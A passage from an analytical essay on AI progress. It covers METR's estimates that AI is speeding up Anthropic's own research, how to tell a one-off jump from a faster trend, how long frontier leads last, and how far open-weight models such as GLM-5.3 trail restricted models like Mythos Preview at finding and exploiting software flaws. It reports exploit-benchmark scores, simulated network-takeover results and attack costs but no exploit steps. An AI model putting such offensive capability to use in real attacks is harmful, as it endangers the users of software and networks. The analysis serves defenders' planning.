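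The result is sensitive to the inputs. With the highest estimate of efficiency gains, tenfold a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The threshold rises if research effort is growing faster than threefold, which is plausible because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. The authors also think the fourfold productivity gain is very probably an overestimate. However, it is an average over a period when the benefit was increasing. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

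The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. The doubling is based on Anthropic's version of ECI, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that share is.

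In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity really doubled over fewer than 4.5 ECI points, that would pass the 15% threshold. METR gave the polls very little weight, because people answered them quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount.

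Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at deciding what to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

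Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it covers all developers' models. METR suggests that it may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Even for Anthropic alone, reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

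OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. However, some pretraining researchers had developed solutions jointly with the company's coding agent. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 29% of attempts at building environments for training and testing models.

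METR also tested whether AI models could improve the training code for a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 when humans do the work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. Code this optimised is hard to improve, but frontier laboratories also work on code that experts have been improving for years.

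The evidence supports some acceleration on checkable tasks, at least at Anthropic, but is much weaker for a self-sustaining loop. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions in METR's report. He says that publishing what drives the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap". If he is right, rivals could copy at least part of the speed-up.

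### When one model leaves the trend

The British AI Security Institute could not tell whether the hacking results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reflected a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, because the two look the same at the time of testing.

Suppose a horizon has been doubling every four months and a new model scores four times the expected value, which puts it eight months ahead. If this is a single jump, later models stay at four times the old trend and every projected date comes eight months earlier. If the doubling time has dropped to two months, the gap keeps growing. The two projections differ by only a factor of two after four months and a factor of four after eight. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that a single model's horizon could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. Telling the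 two possibilities apart would therefore take roughly eight months and several more models.

Capability can jump without a sudden change in the underlying technology. A developer may work for months before releasing anything, and then all the progress appears at once. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a 32-step attack in 3% of attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 97%, it completes the attack in 38% of attempts.

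A second test can help show whether a jump is real. In XBOW's trials, Mythos Preview found about 11 vulnerabilities for each one it missed, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5 and between two and five for older models. That is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the jump from two to 181 working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test. XBOW measured how well models find flaws, which older models could already do, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the task.

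Research on other fields suggests that one record is a reason to expect another soon. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, ranging from superconductors to Formula 1 racing and including 385 AI tasks. Records came in bursts with long waits between them, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took. Yin and Wang attribute this pattern to occasional new designs, each with many parts that people can then improve one by one. Progress is therefore fairly predictable in the short run, but similar tasks diverge widely in the long run. The study measures time in attempts, not months, and counts records without measuring the size of each improvement, so it cannot be used to estimate a doubling time. It is more relevant to a single skill such as exploit writing than to ECI, which averages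 over dozens of tests.

Some later data points already exist for Anthropic's general progress. The company's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 after METR added newer, unreleased models. These figures make a faster trend more likely than a single jump at Mythos Preview, at least on Anthropic's own index. There is no comparable public series for hacking.

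### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth continued. She gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon longer than about 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure for recent models, about a working week, is near the top of her range. One result that high does not make the forecast bad, but her median was clearly too low.

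Projecting from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, gives a similar answer. The formula puts the horizon nine months later at 14 hours with a 196-day doubling time, 23 hours with 131 days and 45 hours with 89 days. A working week is closest to the 45-hour figure. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and it covers only one year.

The British institute's forecasts for hacking also underestimated progress, even after it shortened the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too low as well. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team did not expect a substantial one. A bigger change is still an open question: whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines compute and training efficiency,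 will triple by 2029. In a 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%.

Not every forecast was too low. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had the horizon growing faster than exponentially. In the discussion that tdo started, one reader noted that the scenario projected a horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August, so reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. Another reader noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August, when the best was about 75%. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline for faster AI research.

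On real work, however, the 80% horizon that Naam estimated for OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Forecasters who extrapolated past trends have mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests that a computer can mark, while those who treated test results as a guide to ordinary work have expected too much of models there.

A computer can check whether an exploit works, so writing exploits is closer to the first case. For that skill, four months is a reasonable central estimate of the doubling time, and 89 days is a sensible fast case. AI's ability to carry out complete attacks on actively defended networks will probably improve more slowly.

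## How soon does a rival, or the developer itself, release an equal?

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to vetted users. Anthropic released a slightly stronger model nine weeks after the announcement. The table lists the main closed models that followed, up to mid-November.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Release | Time after Mythos Preview |
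|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | General | 16 days |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | General | 9 weeks |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Restricted | 9 weeks |
| Midsummer | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | General | about 3 months |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | General | 5 months |
| Early September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Restricted | 5 months |
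| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | General | 5 months |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Restricted | 7 months |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | General | 7 months |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Restricted | 7 months |
| 10 to 18 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Google | General | 7 months |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | General | 7 months |
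| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | General | 7 months |

The last three rows come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which compiles the developers' own announcements.

Anthropic now releases its top model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards, and the 5.2 pair works the same way. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 block most cybersecurity tasks, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, so ordinary customers get the successor's general ability without most of its use for hacking. OpenAI gives its hacking models separate names. CNA reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November, it also opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in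 that access tier.

A developer can quickly change its mind about a general release. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 2 June, states that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public seven days later. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic product manager who attributed the timing to greater confidence in the company's guardrails.

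### Did rivals match Mythos Preview at hacking?

GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on the British AI Security Institute's simulated network takeover, but not the version that Anthropic gave its partners. GPT-5.5 and the early version each finished the takeover in three of ten attempts, while the partner version finished six. The partner version also completed the industrial-control simulation three times, and GPT-5.5 did not complete it at all.

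Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better. If two equally good models completed nine of their twenty attempts between them, their scores would differ by at least three more than a third of the time. If they completed only three between them, one model would account for all three about one time in five. AISI's shorter exercises don't show which model is better either. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest, and always solved the sixth when the institute removed the token limit.

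Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. On that score, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal may have been looking at its results. The 90% intervals are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the real gap could be small. On the central estimates, a developer that stays three months ahead of the trend would reach the level of Mythos Preview in early August, four months after Anthropic announced it.

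Two newer benchmarks for writing exploits account for much of Mythos Preview's lead. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with standard defences on. It gives credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to running an attacker's code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in programs including V8 and the Linux kernel, and counts only full success, with those defences off. Academic researchers developed both benchmarks with Anthropic's support and publish the results. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on each. Outsiders can download the other models' full ExploitBench runs but see only average results for the partners' version of Mythos Preview, so its score is harder to check.

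About three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat it on one of these tests, ExploitBench, according to SC Media. The article does not mention who ran the test. The result came somewhat earlier than the August date that Epoch AI's figures imply. It is also the clearest public sign that a rival had matched Mythos Preview in the skill that worried Anthropic most.

Other rivals were much further behind. CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular developed, measures how often a model completes a whole simulated attack. Irregular told Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, its successor Mythos 5 in 36.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which is on general release, in 16.6%. Meta reports that its Muse Spark, released the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview,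 completed none. Yet Muse Spark scores 154.6 on Epoch AI's general index, less than four points below Opus 4.8.

Mythos Preview may never have had a large lead at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. It found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it finds flaws to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

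According to CNA, OpenAI reported by November that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. Mozilla had already fixed 271 Firefox flaws that it found while testing Mythos Preview in the spring. Mythos Preview may have missed the later 81, but new code or a more expensive search could also explain them. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" under its safety framework, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber.

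No disaster followed GPT-5.5's general release, and some sceptics argue that one should have if the model was as good as Mythos Preview. The lack of a disaster is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.5, but it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, which was probably well ahead at writing exploits. It is even weaker evidence about an open-weight equal, because GPT-5.5 is also a closed model.

### What Anthropic predicted

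Anthropic made its most specific forecast in a post of 2 June 2026, when it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models "within 6 to 12 months", or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some accounts misquote the range as 6 to 18 months.

The forecast is about the models other companies will have, which they may or may not release. Anthropic warned that these companies "could release them without safeguards that prevent misuse", but gave no date for an open-weight equal. It also did not define "Mythos-class" by a test score, so people can reasonably disagree about when the forecast has come true.

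Six months was too long an estimate for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within weeks of Anthropic's post. It is still unclear whether "many" companies will follow. The Japanese company Sakana AI says that Fugu Ultra, a system that coordinates several models, matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview in engineering, science and reasoning. The founder of China's 360 Security Technology called his company's Tulongfeng system "China's version of Mythos". Both claims come from sellers, and neither is a measurement of exploit writing. One well-documented rival by November would not fulfil the forecast, but the period that Anthropic named had not yet begun.

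### How long a lead lasts

The record for general ability is longer. Epoch AI identified the model with the highest ECI score on each day since GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures count models, so a developer that replaces its own best model ends one lead and starts another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but at least one of those changes was within OpenAI, when o1 took the lead from o1-mini. Judging by the dates and scores in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another from 10 June 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI therefore led for more than five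 months, though none of the three models led for much more than two.

Many of these leads are also too small to show reliably which model is better. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier rises by about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader, but says several leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference. In June it ranked Fable 5 first with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160, as ProPakistani reported. Its later data reverse the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and their scores are 0.3 points apart.

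Seven weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long a model stays at the top of a general index. A rival may need several months to take a clear lead, but its score may be within the margin of error of the leading model's from the day that model is released. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a separate index, ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second in early September, within days of both launches.

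### Why leads are short

The leading AI developers use similar chips and training methods, and all keep increasing the computing power behind their models. They also aim for much the same product. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* describes OpenAI, Google and Meta rapidly releasing models for coding, reasoning and autonomous work to win over developers and business customers. Models that get better at coding tend to get better at hacking too, as Mythos Preview did.

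Frequent releases shorten leads further. Anthropic has replaced its restricted model three times, after nine, twelve and ten weeks. If three developers each release a flagship every ten weeks, on unrelated schedules, a new one appears every 23 days on average. Even if one developer has a real advantage, a rival's newer model will then often outperform its older one. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagships within ten days.

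Rival developers also work on similar models at the same time. In April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). The sixteen days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-5.5 were far too short to train, test and launch a frontier model, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before the public knew what Mythos Preview could do.

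The timing in that case is therefore evidence against copying. Two companies that expand their computing power at similar rates and use similar methods can independently reach the same level at about the same time. A longer interval makes copying harder to rule out. In the three months before GPT-5.6, a rival could have learned something from Anthropic's published descriptions, or from the model's outputs if it had access to them. To show that it did, investigators would need other evidence, such as records of unusual requests from accounts linked to the rival.

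Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*) relays Ramez Naam's calculation that Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but, on Epoch AI's scale, did not represent faster progress once other developers' models were included. If Naam is right, Anthropic was catching up in general ability as much as breaking new ground, and competitors needed no special discovery to match it. His calculation doesn't cover hacking, where Epoch AI found Mythos Preview well ahead of all other models.

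### When the models actually existed

All these intervals run between public dates, and a developer has a model for some time before it announces it. Release dates may therefore give a false picture of who was ahead and by how much. The relation is simple:

public lag = internal lag + rival's delay − first developer's delay

Delay here means the time from having a working model to announcing it. Suppose one developer has a model on 1 January and announces it on 1 April, while a rival has an equal on 1 March and releases it on 15 April. The rival is two months behind but appears to be only two weeks behind. If the rival instead spent six months testing before release, it would appear five months behind.

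The public record shows a delay for Mythos Preview, but not its length. Nolan notes that a data leak revealed the model in March, before the announcement on 7 April. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that it had been using the model to scan open-source software "for the last few months". Anthropic also stated in a risk report that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data while the public had no access. The unreleased models in METR's later review of Anthropic are further examples.

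Other models give a rough idea of how long the delay can be. Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024, three days after o1 took the lead, and released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. OpenAI may have changed o3 before releasing it, but it already had a better model for nearly all of o1's 98 days at the top. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, according to TecAdmin, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. Training cannot have ended before the data did, so the delay was about five months at most.

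Someone worried about theft should count from the date the model first exists inside the company, because a thief can steal the weights from then on. A defender worried about attackers using the developer's service should count from the date outsiders get access. But a defender who starts preparing on the day a company announces a restricted model should allow for a rival that may already be testing an equal for release.

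## How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and claimed that it was as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. If GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, the preparation window that opened in April lasted less than five months. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from two to ten months, partly because researchers measure different abilities and count from different dates.

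### A gap in time and a gap in score

Researchers usually express the lag as a gap in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

A gap in score compares the best open-weight model with the best closed model on the same day. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had an ECI of 149.9 when it came out on 7 April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, then the highest-scoring model on general release, had 157.7, so the gap in score was 7.8 points. The gap in time was eight months, because GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025.

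Defenders need the gap measured in time, because it shows how long they have. But this measure is very sensitive to small errors in the scores. If GLM-5.1 had scored 3.5 points higher, it would have matched Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, and its lag would have been about four and a half months. Epoch AI's interval for GLM-5.1 extends seven points above the central estimate, although some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike.

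The lag also falls when someone releases a better open-weight model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lag on two dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag at release is the relevant one for the preparation window, because attackers can use the model from that day.

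### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that leading open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about seven points on its general index, the ECI. Its later estimate, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), is an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. The one-month difference is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

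The eight-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI measures growth of 14 points a year at the frontier, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. Edwards and Emberson compare the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Applying the formula above to Epoch AI's scores gives lags of between five and eight months for three leading open-weight models of early 2026 (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). Epoch AI must be matching or averaging the models in some other way to get four months, which is nearer the low end of what its own scores support.

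Raschka uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, 175 days. These figures show no clear trend over two and a half years. He compares each open-weight model only with closed models that the public could use, so the figures exclude restricted models. Counting back 95 days from Kimi K3's release gives 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview had also reached that score, counting from its announcement would make the gap 16 days longer.

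The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, lagged by six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on a private programming test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6, from February.

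A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, and a criminal group could do the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

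### Hacking before GLM-5.3

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking directly and reported that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier. For two models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was four to seven months.

AISI tested the models on 70 of its short exercises. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per exercise and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both results held when AISI raised the limit to 50 million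 tokens and used all 96 of its exercises.

The open-weight models did worse on whole attacks. In The Last Ones, a simulated takeover of a company network, AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. On average, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

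A lag in months can be converted into a difference in time horizon. If the closed frontier's horizon grows steadily, then:

closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. Lyptus also estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as an open model can when the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long when the lag is seven months.

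Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at an AISI network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On exercises that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. When retries are this cheap, a closed model's lead matters less in practice on tasks that an open-weight model sometimes completes.

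CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of just over four months. The table gives its scores in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
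| SWE-bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Open-weight models were four months behind in June, so they matched a model from before the jump in exploit writing. Opus 4.6 had almost never produced a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

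Kimi K3 showed that open-weight models can catch up unevenly. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the attack simulation The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. Measured by a single completed attack, Kimi K3 was less than four months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the simulation.

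Kimi K3 was much further behind on exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, including partial credit, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same comparison. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the last step, running an attacker's code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Raschka's general index put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in the same month, so a defender who relied on that index would have underestimated how far open-weight models lagged in writing exploits.

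### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on or about 28 August, after its two-week delay. If the model equalled Mythos Preview, the lag depends on which event it is measured from.

| Starting event | Date in 2026 | Time until about 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| A data leak reveals Mythos Preview | March | 5 to 6 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 4.7 months |
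| OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 on general release | 23 April | 4.2 months |
| Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release | 9 June | 2.6 months |

An error of a few days in the August date would change these figures by only a tenth or two of a month, but the choice of starting event matters much more. Defenders learned on 7 April what to prepare for, so they had 4.7 months to prepare. The 2.6-month figure is the lag behind the first publicly available Mythos-class model, and is the sort of figure Raschka's method would produce. It exaggerates how quickly hacking ability spread, because Fable 5 had safeguards against that use.

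The evidence that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview is good for finding flaws, mixed for exploiting them, and weak for complete attacks. Z.ai's own figures, which CNA notes nobody had verified, put GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but behind it at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, the scores were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, so time was probably not the main thing holding GLM-5.3 back.

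Mythos 5 is a stronger model than Mythos Preview, though. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Scores from two testers with different setups can easily differ by more than three points, so the closeness of these two scores alone proves little.

Anthropic then tested both models itself. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. These numbers are much lower than the percentages above because they leave out partial credit. The difference of six could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the dangers of an open-weight rival, but no obvious reason to understate its own model's lead. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,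 Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recalled their prediction that such abilities would spread to other models and wrote that "those models have now arrived".

Its other experiments suggest that the result extends beyond one public benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic collection, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. That puts GLM-5.3 ahead of the best models of February, but doesn't show how close it came to Mythos Preview. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes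 of a person's.

Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. These fixes point to the flaws, so the task is easier than starting with nothing, but real attackers do it too.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out complete attacks. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was the best result Irregular had found for any open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about a week after GLM-5.3's weights, completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test. The scenarios were not identical, and Astra is stronger than Mythos Preview, so the comparison does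 not show whether GLM-5.3 had reached the April level. It does show that an open-weight model can match a restricted model at one skill and still be far behind the current frontier.

The Straits Times reports that CAISI's overall judgment in September was that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by around four months at hacking. Four months before late August is late April, within days of GPT-5.5's release and about three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. That fits the view that GLM-5.3 had roughly matched those two models.

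Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, appears to disagree. Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many tests, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Its headline finding gives no starting date, and two readings are possible:

- Counting back from the release of the weights leads to a date between late January and late February. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were then the leading models for hacking, and Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview.
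- Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the finding, leads to a date between mid-March and mid-April. That period includes the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Researchers more often count from the release, which favours the February reading. But AISI's short exercises and CAISI's tests had already put GLM-5.2 at that level in June, and GLM-5.3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. This makes the October reading more plausible than it first looks, though the February reading could still be right, because a model can improve greatly at exploit writing and still lag on the other tests in the index. Until the starting date is clear, Epoch AI's figure should not count as evidence that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview or that it fell short.

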